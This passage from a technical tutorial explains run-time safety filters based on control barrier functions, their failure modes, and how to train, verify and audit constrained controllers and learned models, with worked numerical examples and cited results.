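For example, a cart might have to keep its position p at or below 1. It chooses an action ten times a second and can change its speed v by at most 1 per second. At p = 0.9 and v = 0.8, every action keeps the cart below 1 for the next tenth of a second, so this filter allows them all, even further acceleration. But even if the cart brakes fully, it reaches 0.975 with a speed of 0.7, and from there every action takes it past 1 in the next step. The filter then has no action it can allow. Massiani and colleagues note this risk for rules that only keep the next state out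 of the failure set.

The filter must allow only actions that lead to a state from which the system can stay safe. It can use the whole viability kernel, which is the set of all such states, or a smaller set in which the system can always remain. A smaller set is often easier to compute, but the filter then forbids some safe actions.

### The barrier condition

A control barrier function h(x) describes such a set. It is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside, so it measures the remaining margin, like −g(x) in the earlier notation. The filter allows an action only if

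dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x),

where dh/dt is the rate at which the action changes the margin and α is a positive number. With α = 2, the margin may shrink by at most 1 per second when it is 0.5, by at most 0.1 per second when it is 0.05, and not at all at the edge. A margin that obeys this condition never falls below its starting value times e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it. The function h counts as a control barrier function only if every state has at least one available action that meets the condition.

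Older methods forbade any decrease in h, so a system with a margin of 0.5 could never move to a safe point with a margin of 0.4. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) loosened this rule inside the safe set and kept it at the edge. The paper also covers functions that grow without bound at the edge, including a logarithmic one from optimisation, which explains the name "barrier". Most researchers now prefer h because it is also defined outside the safe set.

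Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, state the main theorem. A system that starts in the safe set stays there at every moment if

- h is a control barrier function,
- the slope of h is not zero anywhere on the edge, and
- the controller always chooses allowed actions, and a change of state changes its action by at most a proportional amount.

The requirement on the slope rules out some ways of writing h. For the limit x ≤ 1, 1 − x and (1 − x)³ describe the same safe set. But the slope of (1 − x)³ is zero at x = 1, so at that point the condition allows any speed in either direction.

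Conversely, if the set is closed and bounded, the slope requirement is met, and some controller can keep the system inside the set, then h satisfies the barrier condition throughout it. The condition therefore doesn't rule out any set of this kind in which a controller could keep the system.

### A filter for one variable

Suppose the agent chooses the rate u at which x changes, so dx/dt = u, and x must not exceed 1. With h = 1 − x, the condition becomes u ≤ α(1 − x), and the filter returns the smaller of the agent's proposed u and α(1 − x).

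With α = 1, an agent that always proposes u = 0.5 moves freely until x = 0.5, where the filter starts to slow it. If the agent always proposes 2 and starts at x = 0, the filter intervenes from the beginning and x follows 1 − e^(−t). It reaches 0.63 after one second, 0.95 after three and 0.993 after five, but never passes 1.

With several variables, the filter picks the allowed action nearest to the proposed one. In most robot models the action affects dh/dt linearly, so the allowed actions form a half-space and the projection formula for half-spaces gives the nearest one. With several barrier conditions, or limits on the motors, the filter must solve a small optimisation problem at every step.

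Ames and colleagues describe a filter for cruise control in which h is the distance to the vehicle ahead minus the product of the car's speed and a fixed time gap. With a gap of 2 seconds and a speed of 25 m/s, h is zero at 50 metres. The car holds the driver's chosen speed only when the barrier condition allows it.

### The time step

The theorem applies to a controller that adjusts its action continuously, but a computer holds each action for a short time d. In the one-variable example, the fastest allowed action multiplies the margin by 1 − αd in each step, so the margin halves when αd = 0.5 and the system reaches the limit in one step when αd = 1.

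If αd is above 1, the guarantee fails. With α = 5 and d = 0.3, αd is 1.5, so a single step from 0 lands at 1.5. The next two steps lead to 0.75 and 1.125. If αd is above 2, the overshoots grow instead of shrinking. Each of these actions satisfies the barrier condition when the filter checks it, so the fault would appear in a log of positions but not in a log of the filter's checks.

In this example, the designer only has to keep α at or below 1/d. More generally, the designer can apply the condition to the predicted next state, requiring its margin to be at least 1 − αd times the current margin, with αd no larger than 1. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) cites several versions of the theory for controllers that act at fixed intervals, including one for systems whose inputs take effect with a delay.

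### Limited actuators

For the cart, h = 1 − p doesn't work without modification. The margin h shrinks at the cart's speed v, which can't change instantly, so the choice of acceleration has no immediate effect on dh/dt.

Ames and colleagues describe a version that limits the second derivative of h instead, requiring d²h/dt² ≥ −k₁·h − k₂·dh/dt. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2, the cart's acceleration may be at most (1 − p) − 2v, and the guarantee holds if the cart starts with v no larger than 1 − p. But this formula doesn't account for how strong the brakes are. At p = −1 and v = 2 it requires a deceleration of 2, twice the cart's maximum, although full braking would still stop the cart exactly at 1.

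Their other construction starts from an evasive manoeuvre the system can actually perform, such as full braking or a swerve. The function h(x) is the smallest margin the system would reach if it began the manoeuvre at x. For a cart moving forwards, full braking takes a distance of v²/2, so

h = 1 − p − v²/2,

and the barrier condition limits the acceleration to αh/v − 1. At the edge of the safe set this demands full braking and never more. Under smoothness conditions, Ames and colleagues state that the resulting h is a control barrier function and that the manoeuvre itself always meets the condition. A poor manoeuvre is still safe, but it shrinks the set. If the cart's manoeuvre used only half its braking power, it would need a margin of 0.64 at v = 0.8 instead of 0.32.

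A formula for h exists only in some cases. Without one, the filter has to simulate the manoeuvre from the current state and estimate the slope of h numerically, which takes more computation as the number of state variables grows.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, measured what happens when a filter ignores the limit on acceleration. Their cart had to stay between −1 and 1 but earned more reward the closer it came to 2 or −2. They trained an agent through a filter designed for a cart that can change its speed instantly. Of the runs that could have stayed safe, 99.95% did so with α = 0.5 and none did with α = 3.

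### Inaccurate models

Suppose x in the one-variable example also drifts upwards at a rate w unknown to the designer. If the agent keeps pushing towards the limit, x settles where α(1 − x) + w = 0, at 1 + w/α. With w = 0.1, x settles at 1.1 for α = 1 and 1.02 for α = 5. The violation is small and doesn't grow, because the condition requires the margin to increase outside the safe set. Ames and colleagues regard this as a practical advantage, since noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of the safe set. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) analyse such disturbances more generally in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*.

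A larger α reduces the violation but limits the filter to shorter time steps. If the designer has an upper bound on the drift, subtracting that bound from the allowed speed eliminates the violation. The filter then stops the agent short of the limit whenever the drift is smaller than the bound.

An error in the modelled motor strength can be harder to notice. If the system moves twice as fast as the model predicts, x still never passes 1 when the controller acts continuously. But when the controller acts in discrete time steps, a filter set to αd = 0.8 behaves as if αd were 1.6, and x overshoots 1.

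### Safe but stuck

A filter can keep a robot safe and also prevent it from ever reaching its goal. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, study a robot that can move in any direction on a plane. Its goal is the origin, and a round obstacle with a radius of 1.5 is centred at (0, 3). The controller tries to reduce the function

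V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²),

which is zero at the goal, while the barrier condition keeps the robot out of the obstacle.

At the top of the obstacle, (0, 4.5), the quickest way to reduce V is to move straight down. The barrier condition rules this out, so the robot stops. It also returns there if nudged sideways, because V increases on both sides. Moving a small angle θ around the circle raises V by about 6.75θ² through the sideways term and lowers it by about 3.4θ² through the loss of height. In the simulation by Reis and colleagues, even a robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, failed to reach the goal.

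The weight of 6 on sideways distance causes the trap. With a weight below 3, moving round the circle lowers V, and any small disturbance sends the robot past the obstacle. Reis and colleagues propose a controller that rotates V around the goal whenever the robot is near the obstacle and the pull of the goal lines up with the obstacle's edge. They prove that this leaves no stopping points on the edge if h is convex and the robot can move in every direction. In their simulations, the robot reached the goal from every starting point.

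A designer can detect a deadlock by checking whether the filter has been correcting the same proposed action for a long time while the robot hardly moves. Counting safety violations won't help, because a deadlock doesn't cause any.

### When no action is allowed

Sometimes no available action meets the barrier condition. A gust may have pushed the robot too far, the motors may be weaker than modelled, or two barrier conditions may conflict. The filter's optimisation problem then has no solution, and if the program only returns an error, the robot receives no command.

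A common fallback is to add a slack variable s ≥ 0, which loosens the condition to dh/dt ≥ −αh − s. The filter then minimises half the squared distance from the proposed action plus c·s. Because c·s is an exact penalty, s stays at zero as long as an allowed action exists and c is large enough.

In the one-variable example at x = 1, an agent that proposes u = 2 needs a correction of 2, so the penalty weight c must be at least 2. With c = 1, the filter returns u = 1 and x passes the limit, even though the agent could have stopped. If the penalty is on the squared slack, no finite c keeps x within the limit. With (c/2)·s², c = 9 and α = 1, the same agent pushes x to 1.22 and holds it there.

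The necessary c can also depend on the state. For the cart with h = 1 − p − v²/2, a change in acceleration changes dh/dt by only v times as much, so c·v must be at least 2 for the filter to turn a proposal of full acceleration into full braking at the edge. With c = 20, the filter doesn't brake fully below a speed of 0.1, and an agent that always proposes full acceleration creeps past the limit at a steady speed of 0.05. This steady speed is 1/c, so a larger c reduces it but doesn't bring it to zero. The designer doesn't have to choose c if the filter first finds the smallest possible slack and then picks, from the actions that achieve it, the one nearest to the proposal.

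The invariance theorem does not apply when the slack is above zero. The fallback then only keeps the margin from shrinking faster than necessary at that instant, which may not be the best way to limit the eventual damage. A designer should therefore record every step with positive slack as having no guarantee.

In some published controllers, such as the program that Ames and colleagues give for combining safety with a goal, the slack variable loosens only the requirement to approach the goal. The barrier condition stays strict, so the program can still have no solution if the actuators are too weak.

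### Training an agent through a filter

A filter can protect an agent from its own mistakes during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of including one. The designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the agent proposes actions and sees only their results, and the training algorithm doesn't need to change. Alternatively, the designer can make the filter the last layer of the policy, so that training computes how changing the proposed action would change the filtered one.

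The best achievable reward is provably the same for both placements of the filter. For one family of algorithms, which choose actions at random and estimate the value of states rather than actions, even the training updates are identical. The placement matters for algorithms with deterministic policies. These train a second network, called the critic, to estimate the value of each action, and then change the policy in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

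Filtering has the same difficulty as network layers that enforce constraints. The filter turns many unsafe proposals into one safe action, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. If the second of an action's two coordinates may be at most 1, the filter changes both (0.3, 2) and (0.3, 5) to (0.3, 1), so the agent can't tell that it should lower the second coordinate. It can still learn from changes to the first coordinate. At a corner of the allowed set, where several limits apply at once, it may lose information about every coordinate.

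If the filter is part of the environment, a perfect critic assigns the same value to all these proposals, so its slope in the direction of the correction is zero. A real critic's errors can create enough slope for the policy to keep moving. If the filter is part of the policy, the filter's own slope in that direction is exactly zero, however accurate the critic is.

### Penalising the correction

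Penalising the size of the correction restores the missing slope. The penalty is usually w times the squared distance between the proposed and filtered actions. With w = 0.5, the penalty is 8 for the proposal (0.3, 5) and 0.5 for (0.3, 2), so the agent learns to move back towards the allowed set.

When the filter is part of the environment, the designer subtracts this penalty from the reward, and the critic learns to account for later corrections too. When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward can't help, because the filter's slope is still zero. The designer can instead add the penalty to the policy's training loss. This moves proposals to the edge of the allowed set but no further inside. Markgraf and colleagues therefore also train a second critic that estimates the total future penalties for each proposal.

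They tested these methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table shows average returns over seven training runs of TD3, which learns a deterministic policy. Returns closer to zero are better, and each penalty's result is the best from four values of w.

| Task | Environment | Environment, reward penalty | Policy | Policy, loss penalty | Policy, second critic |
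|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a penalty, placing the filter in the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because some training runs never converged. Both remedies improved it on every task. In a statistical test by Markgraf and colleagues, at least one remedy matched or beat the environment version with a penalty on each task. Choosing the best of four weights makes the penalised versions look somewhat better than they should, and returns varied a lot between runs. Training with the filter in the policy took about 3 to 12 times as long.

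A penalty on corrections changes what the agent optimises, so too large a weight can make the agent perform worse. On the pendulum, a weight of 2 in the reward eliminated corrections but lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. On the obstacle task, where the best route runs close to the obstacles, Markgraf and colleagues also tried A2C, an algorithm that chooses actions at random. A weight of 1 in the reward lowered its return from −19.5 to −50.2 and raised the number of corrections per episode from 57 to 100.

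The designer has to keep the filter in place even after successful training, because the best quadrotor agent in the table still needed an average of 46 corrections per episode.

### What filtering costs in reward

A perfect filter keeps the system in the viability kernel and changes only the actions that would take it out. In theory, the best reward an agent can earn through such a filter equals the best reward of any safe policy, according to a 2026 theorem by Oh and colleagues that Zhang and colleagues apply. An agent that learns with the filter in place therefore needs no safety term in its objective.

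A barrier condition with a small α is not perfect in this sense, because it slows the system well before the limit. Suppose an agent in the one-variable example starts at x = 0 and receives a reward of x per second, discounted by e^(−t). If it could move to the limit at once and stop there, its total reward would be 1. With the filter, its total is at most α/(1 + α), which is 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.9 for α = 9. With a time step of d and α = 1/d, the filter forbids only moves that would pass the limit, so it is perfect for this system.

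The cart experiments by Zhang and colleagues are consistent with the theorem. The optimal controller had a return of −219.37, and an agent trained through an exact barrier filter reached −219.40.

Adding a filter only after training can reduce an agent's return much more, because the nearest safe action isn't always a good one. When Zhang and colleagues trained an agent without letting it adapt to their learned filter, the cart's return fell from −220.6 to −230.5. In a Safety Gym task where a simulated car drives in a circle within boundaries, the return fell from 19.2 to 9.0. The share of safe runs also fell slightly, to about 98% in each task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the unadapted agent proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the training data and made a good filter harder to learn.

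### Filters learned from experience

For a walking robot, a designer may have neither a usable model nor a formula for h. FAITH, the method of Zhang and colleagues, learns the filter by trial and error. It starts from a harm function, which is positive when a state is unsafe and measures how badly. A network called the safety critic estimates Q(s, a), the highest harm the system will ever reach if it takes action a in state s and then behaves as safely as possible. The estimate follows the rule

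Q(s, a) = max(harm in s, lowest Q available in the next state).

An action is safe if Q is zero or less. When the cart is at p = 0.9 with v = 0.8, even full braking takes it to p = 1.22. This gives the lowest available Q, about 0.22, so no action is safe.

Searching for the nearest safe action at every step would be slow for a robot with many joints, so a second network learns to output the correction directly. Its training loss is the squared size of the correction plus λ·max(0, Q + δ), where δ is a small safety margin. The second term is again a penalty on violations, and λ has to be large enough. In runs where the cart could stay safe, it did so 99.99% of the time with half the standard λ, but only 0.01% of the time with a quarter of it.

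The same loss also covers states in which no action is safe. The penalty then applies to every action, and the filter moves towards the one with the lowest predicted harm. If the filter minimises its loss exactly, the predicted harm of its choice exceeds the lowest possible value by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between two actions. For the cart, D is 2, so with λ = 1,000 the difference is at most 0.004. A trained filter meets this bound only up to its learning error. The bound also applies only to predicted harm, so it gives no protection if the critic underestimates the harm of an action.

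In simulation, the cart made no avoidable violation in 4,096 test runs with varied starting states. In the about 350 runs that began too close to the limit or too fast to avoid a violation, its average peak harm matched the optimal controller's. Zhang and colleagues then trained a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints to walk while keeping its whole body out of a protected region, such as the space around a person. They compared FAITH with an unfiltered agent and with barrier filters that used a simplified model and corrected only the robot's walking velocity.

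| Filter | Safe runs, walking | Return, walking | Safe runs, after a push | Return, after a push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Simplified barrier, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Simplified barrier, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

When walking, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return, and about two of its 4,096 runs were unsafe. After a push, its advantage over the most cautious barrier filter was less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. Its return was lower in the push test because the robot learned to fall away from the protected region when it couldn't avoid the region while standing, and falling didn't count as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues also ran the controller on a real humanoid, with boxes in place of a person, but report no failure rates for those trials.

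### Proving that a learned barrier is valid

Zhang and colleagues claim no formal safety guarantee for FAITH, and thousands of safe test runs don't provide one. If 4,096 independent runs contain no violation, the true violation rate could be as high as 0.07% at the 95% confidence level. This bound applies only to starting states and disturbances like those in the test.

A proof has to show that every state in the safe set has an available action that meets the barrier condition. If h, the system's motion and the backup controller are all polynomials, a computer can sometimes find such a proof by writing the relevant expressions as sums of squares, which can never be negative. Ames and colleagues describe a procedure that searches for h and the proof together by fixing some of the unknowns, solving for the others and repeating. Researchers have used it to compute barriers for lane keeping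 and cruise control. The barrier it finds may enclose a smaller safe set than necessary.

A designer can test a neural network, which is not usually a polynomial, on a grid of states. Suppose dh/dt + αh, under some backup controller, changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state lies within a distance r of a tested one. If dh/dt + αh is at least L·r at every tested state, the barrier condition holds everywhere. With 100 test values per variable, this takes 10,000 tests for the cart, which has two state variables, but a trillion for a quadrotor with six. For a humanoid with 29 joints, each with an angle and a speed, the number of tests would have more than a hundred digits.

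## Choosing a method and checking what it guarantees

The choice of method depends mainly on what the designer knows about the safe set and on when a violation would do harm. In the table, "stage" refers to the four guarantees introduced at the start: a safe optimum, a safe returned solution, safe iterates and a safe running system.

| Method | What it promises | Stage | What the designer must know | First sign of failure |
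|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted-sum penalty | The best trade-off at a chosen price, with no limit on the violation | Optimum | The Lagrange multiplier, if there is a limit to meet, and that the problem is convex | The result breaks the limit or stops far inside it |
| Exact penalty | Every unsafe point scores worse than the best safe one | Optimum | An upper bound on the gain per unit of violation | The result moves when the coefficient doubles |
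| Adaptive multiplier | The result meets the limit if the solution and the multiplier both settle | Returned solution | The constraint value at each step, and that some solution meets the limit | The multiplier swings or keeps growing |
| Projection | Every projected point is in the safe set | Every iterate | An exact description of the safe set | The violation exceeds the solver's tolerance |
| Log barrier with limited steps | Every point keeps some margin | Every iterate | A safe starting point and bounds on how fast the constraint can change | The margin shrinks more than the step rule predicts |
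| Run-time filter | The system never leaves the safe set | Running system | How the system moves, how strong its actuators are, and a set it can stay in | No allowed action exists |

### Six questions in order

A designer can narrow the choice by answering six questions, separately for each condition that the solution should meet.

1. Is it a requirement? If a small excess is acceptable in return for a large enough gain, a weighted-sum penalty is enough, and its coefficient is the price of one unit of excess. The other questions apply only to requirements.
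2. Does the designer know the safe set? With a formula, every method in the table is possible. If the designer can only measure the constraint at points already tried, projection is impossible, but multipliers and barriers still work.
3. Is a safe starting point available? A barrier method needs one with some margin. Without one, the designer has to look for it in a simulation or use a penalty or multiplier.
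4. May the search visit unsafe points? If it runs only inside a computer, it usually may, and an exact penalty or a multiplier is often simplest. If each iterate is a trial on a real machine, the designer needs projection or a barrier with limited steps.
5. Does the system act over time? The constraint must then describe the states from which failure is still avoidable, and a filter should enforce it in operation, whichever method trained the policy.
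6. Is projection affordable? For a box, a half-space or a ball it takes a few operations. If each projection needs a long numerical search, a barrier or a multiplier is usually better.

Some combinations of answers rule out every method. If there is no formula and no safe starting point, and unsafe trials are unacceptable, the designer has to learn more about the system before optimising anything.

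Ramirez and colleagues propose a shorter framework for deep learning. They ask whether the quantity is a requirement, whether the feasible set has a structure the designer can exploit, and how large the problem is. If the set has such a structure, they would enforce feasibility directly, for instance by projection. If it doesn't and the problem is small, they suggest sequential quadratic programming, which repeatedly solves a simplified problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. This usually takes far fewer iterations than a gradient method, but each iteration requires too much computation for a large neural network. For large networks, they would start with a plain Lagrangian update and add damping if it oscillates.

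Both lists start with the same question, and asking about structure covers most of questions 2 and 6. Ramirez and colleagues don't ask about safe starting points, harmful iterates or running systems, which matter less when a network trains on stored data. Someone training a robot on the factory floor needs to ask about these, but someone training an image classifier can skip them and ask about scale instead.

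### A robot arm with three conditions

Suppose a robot arm polishes metal parts. Its elbow must not turn beyond 2 radians, the arm must not press on a part with more than 50 newtons, and its owner would like it to use little energy. The designer has a formula for the elbow limit but can only measure the force, using a sensor whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 newton.

Low energy use is a preference, so the designer adds a weighted energy term to the objective, which is the polishing time. With a weight of 0.02 seconds per joule, a movement that takes 1 second longer is worthwhile if it saves more than 50 joules.

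The elbow limit is a known box constraint, so projection takes almost no computation. But the elbow can't stop instantly. If its motor can decelerate it at 5 rad/s², it needs 1²/(2 × 5) = 0.1 radians to stop from 1 rad/s. So a filter has to start braking by 1.9 radians at that speed, and earlier at higher speeds.

There is no formula for the force, and every trial presses on a real part, but a light touch is a safe starting point. A log barrier with measured margins therefore suits this case. Before tuning, the designer should work out how much the force can rise during an emergency stop. Suppose the force rises by at most 10 newtons per millimetre, the arm presses at up to 20 mm/s, and it needs up to 20 milliseconds to react and stop. The force can then rise by 4 newtons before the arm stops. With another 3 newtons allowed for sensor error, the emergency stop has to begin at a reading of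 43 newtons to keep the force within 50.

The average force must stay well below 43 newtons, or sensor noise will keep stopping the arm. At 38 newtons, with independent, normally distributed errors and 100 readings a second, a false stop happens about once in ten hours of pressing. The designer therefore tunes the arm to a limit of 38 newtons rather than 50.

If 16 readings at the current setting average 34 newtons, the average has a standard error of 0.25 newtons. Allowing three standard errors leaves a margin of 38 − 34.75 = 3.25 newtons. The step rule divides the margin by twice the steepest slope, so the arm can press 3.25/(2 × 10), or about 0.16 millimetres, deeper. The force is then at most about 36.4 newtons.

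The arm's guarantees differ by condition. Energy use has no guarantee. The elbow limit holds at every moment if the motor brakes as strongly as the designer assumed. The force limit holds with high probability if no part is stiffer than 10 newtons per millimetre. With a part twice as stiff, the force would rise by 8 newtons before the arm stopped. If the sensor also read 3 newtons too low, the force would reach 54 newtons.

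### Auditing a claim

An auditor should find the assumption the guarantee depends on and test whether it holds. For the arm, this means pressing it against the stiffest part it will ever touch and measuring how fast the force rises. For a filter, it means measuring braking under the heaviest load. For an exact penalty, the auditor can double the coefficient and solve again. Raising a coefficient that is already above the threshold doesn't change the set of optimal solutions, so if the total violation changes, the original coefficient was too small or the solver hadn't reached the optimum.

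The auditor should also ask for the constraint violation alongside the objective. In the small problem, which minimises (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, the unsafe point 1.5 has an objective of 0.25 and the best safe point has 1, so ranking by objective alone puts the unsafe point first. *CAPSULE* (2026) reports the same effect in a comparison of a safe learning method with TRPO-Lagrangian on simulated robots. It attributes TRPO-Lagrangian's higher rewards in one task to violations of the safety constraints.

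An average can hide large violations. *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2026) reports that its learned solver has a mean violation of 0.024%, a 99th percentile of 0.64% and a maximum of 1.40%, about 58 times the mean. Whether a 1.40% violation matters depends on the application, and readers can't judge that from the mean alone.

*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) gives an example from language processing, using a training method that requires the error to fall by a set fraction, on average, from each layer of a network to the next. In one model trained with a required reduction of 20%, the error fell by any amount in only 70.8% of the individual steps between layers on test data.

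With several constraints, averages can be even more misleading. Suppose one constraint function is −3 on half of all inputs and +1 on the other half, and a second has these values swapped. Both average −1, so both constraints hold on average, yet every input breaks one of them. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Everywhere Learning* and argue for constraints that hold on every input.

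For agents, a compromise is to limit the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst runs. In the earlier example, where a policy has zero cost in 99 runs and a cost of 1,000 in one, the average is 100 over the worst tenth of runs and 10 over all runs. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses this measure to update a Lagrange multiplier and proves that the measure gives a stronger signal of violation than the expected cost.

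### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a violation. If the true probability of a violation per trial is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, log(1 − p) is about −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on p is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of 3,000 clean trials would be less than 5%.

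After 3,000 trials without a failure, a machine that runs 10,000 times a year could still fail ten times a year. Supporting a failure rate of one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure. The trials must also be independent. Three thousand consecutive steps of one run do not count as 3,000 independent trials, because a run that starts in an easy situation may stay in one.

Using the test to choose among designs also weakens the evidence. If a team tests 20 versions that each fail in 0.1% of trials, the chance that at least one passes 3,000 trials without a failure is 64%. The team should retest the chosen version with new trials.

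The calculation fails when conditions change, because p describes only the test conditions. Suppose 1% of the 3,000 trials took place on a wet floor. Those 30 trials, all without a failure, show only that the failure rate on wet floors is below about 10%. If the floor is wet half the time in operation, the overall failure rate could be about 5%, which is 50 times the limit from the test. More trials on dry floors wouldn't reveal this. The auditor has to list the conditions that matter and test each one enough times.

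According to *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026), neural solvers that seem almost perfect on familiar problems break constraints much more often when the difficulty changes. More computation per problem reduces these violations but doesn't eliminate them.

### Constraints on new data

Some constraints apply to each output separately, such as a limit on a joint angle, and a designer can build a model so that it is guaranteed to meet them on new inputs. The network layer of Zhao and colleagues does this for linear constraints. *SaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2021) does it for linear models by turning training into a satisfiability problem, in which a solver searches for parameters that provably meet the constraints on all inputs.

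Other constraints depend on the data, such as a limit on the share of false alarms. The designer sees only a sample but needs the limit to hold for the population it came from. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, prove that, under standard conditions, a limit on an average that holds in training holds in the population with a probability that approaches only one half. If the objective improves towards the limit, the solver stops with the training average exactly at the limit, so the population average is about as likely to be above it as below it. More data reduces the size of the violation without making it less likely.

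The population is less likely to meet every constraint when there are several. If five uncorrelated constraints are all at their limits, the chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Training to a slightly stricter limit than the real one solves this problem. For one constraint and 95% confidence, the margin between the two limits is 1.645 times the standard error of the training average. If an email filter may wrongly block at most 5% of genuine messages and the designer has 10,000 of them, the standard error is about 0.22 percentage points, so the designer should train to a limit of about 4.6%. Xue and colleagues achieve the same effect by requiring the constraint to hold under every slight reweighting of the training data, which is easier to optimise.

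They tested this on census data with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They limited the difference between the share of men and the share of women predicted to earn that much. Over 100 repetitions, ordinary training met the limit on new data about half the time. Their method met it about as often as intended, and raising the intended rate to 95% increased the model's error rate by about 2%. The theory assumes a large sample, a smooth problem and a single solution, so a large neural network that memorises its training data could meet the limit less than half the time.

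Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, address memorisation by using one half of the data to set the model's parameters and the other half to set the multipliers. This makes the constraints much harder to overfit, because a network may have millions of parameters but there is only one multiplier per constraint. In their theory, the gap between the violation on the second half and on new data doesn't depend on the model's complexity.

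The table shows their results with one training algorithm, averaged over 100 runs. Each violation reported is the largest across all constraints, and a negative number means the model met every constraint with some margin.

| Prediction task | Training violation, undivided data | New-data violation, undivided | New-data violation, split | New-data error, undivided | New-data error, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
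| Crime rates | 0 | 0.022 | −0.008 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Matching business records | 0.026 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Income | 0 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Reoffending | −0.005 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Splitting the data reduced violations on three of the four tasks, but it increased the error on those tasks because the model had less data to learn from. It didn't help with the fourth task, matching business records. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) also found the worst generalisation on a business-matching task, with violations of 0 to 0.095 in training and 0.075 to 0.19 on new data. It attributes this to the 16 constraints on separate regions, some of which had very little data. On its largest datasets, training results were much closer to results on new data. An auditor should therefore ask how many examples are used to measure each constraint,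 as well as how large the dataset is.

Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023) report a more discouraging result in *Balancing Act*, which studies pruning. Pruning removes most of a network's weights to make it smaller, and can reduce accuracy much more for some groups of people than for others. They limited how far any group's loss of accuracy could exceed the overall loss. Their method was the only one tested that reliably met such limits on the training data, but none of the methods prevented the disparities on unseen data.

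Theoretical results are more encouraging, but their guarantees are weaker. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) shows that learning under constraints is, in learning-theory terms, as hard as learning without them. It guarantees that the result will probably come close to meeting the constraints, but such a result could still break them slightly half the time. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) notes that earlier guarantees for non-convex problems also leave an error that no amount of data removes.

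For a broad class of kernel models, they trace this error to a property of the problem. The optimal multipliers may determine only an average over several models, none of which is both optimal and within the constraints. The two-action agent in the section on multipliers had the same difficulty. The dual function gives the best value of the Lagrangian for each multiplier. If it has no kink at the optimum, for example, the remaining error vanishes. The proof also needs an assumption about how the trained models behave as the amount of data grows.

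Constraints on every case are harder to learn than constraints on averages. Boero and colleagues give each data point its own multiplier, which is large where a rare kind of case strongly affects the objective, and a sample may contain no such cases. They therefore cap the multipliers, which makes learning more reliable. But a cap has the same effect as a finite penalty coefficient on the violation, so the model may break the constraint wherever meeting it would need a larger multiplier, and for a safety requirement those may be the cases that matter most.

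### When the written constraint is wrong

All of these methods enforce the constraint as the designer wrote it, even if it is wrong. The boiler example showed this for projection. If the true limit in the small problem is 0.9 but the designer writes x ≤ 1, an exact penalty and a multiplier also lead to x = 1, and increasing the penalty coefficient doesn't change this. A log barrier with μ = 0.01 leads to 0.995, and a run-time filter lets the system approach 1. Each result exceeds the true limit by about 0.1, but checking the written constraint finds no violations.

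Optimisation makes errors in the written constraint more dangerous. If the written constraint wrongly accepts one design in 100, a random choice among the accepted designs will rarely pick it, but an optimiser will pick it every time if it has the best objective value. Such a design often has the best value because it breaks the true constraint.

Designers often replace the quantity they care about with one that is easier to optimise. For example, they may care about a classifier's accuracy but limit its loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer. Suppose there are two possible answers. One model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 in 90 cases and 0.49 in the other 10, so its accuracy is 90% and its loss is 0.080. Another gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 in all 100 cases, so its accuracy is 100% and its loss is 0.105.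 A limit of 0.09 on the loss would accept the first model and reject the second, even though the second is more accurate.

Rahimi and colleagues warn that a convex substitute is generally not guaranteed to preserve constraints such as a limit on false positives. Hashemizadeh and colleagues reduce the problem by using the loss only to compute gradients for the network's weights. They update the multipliers with the measured accuracy, so the penalty keeps growing as long as the real constraint is violated.

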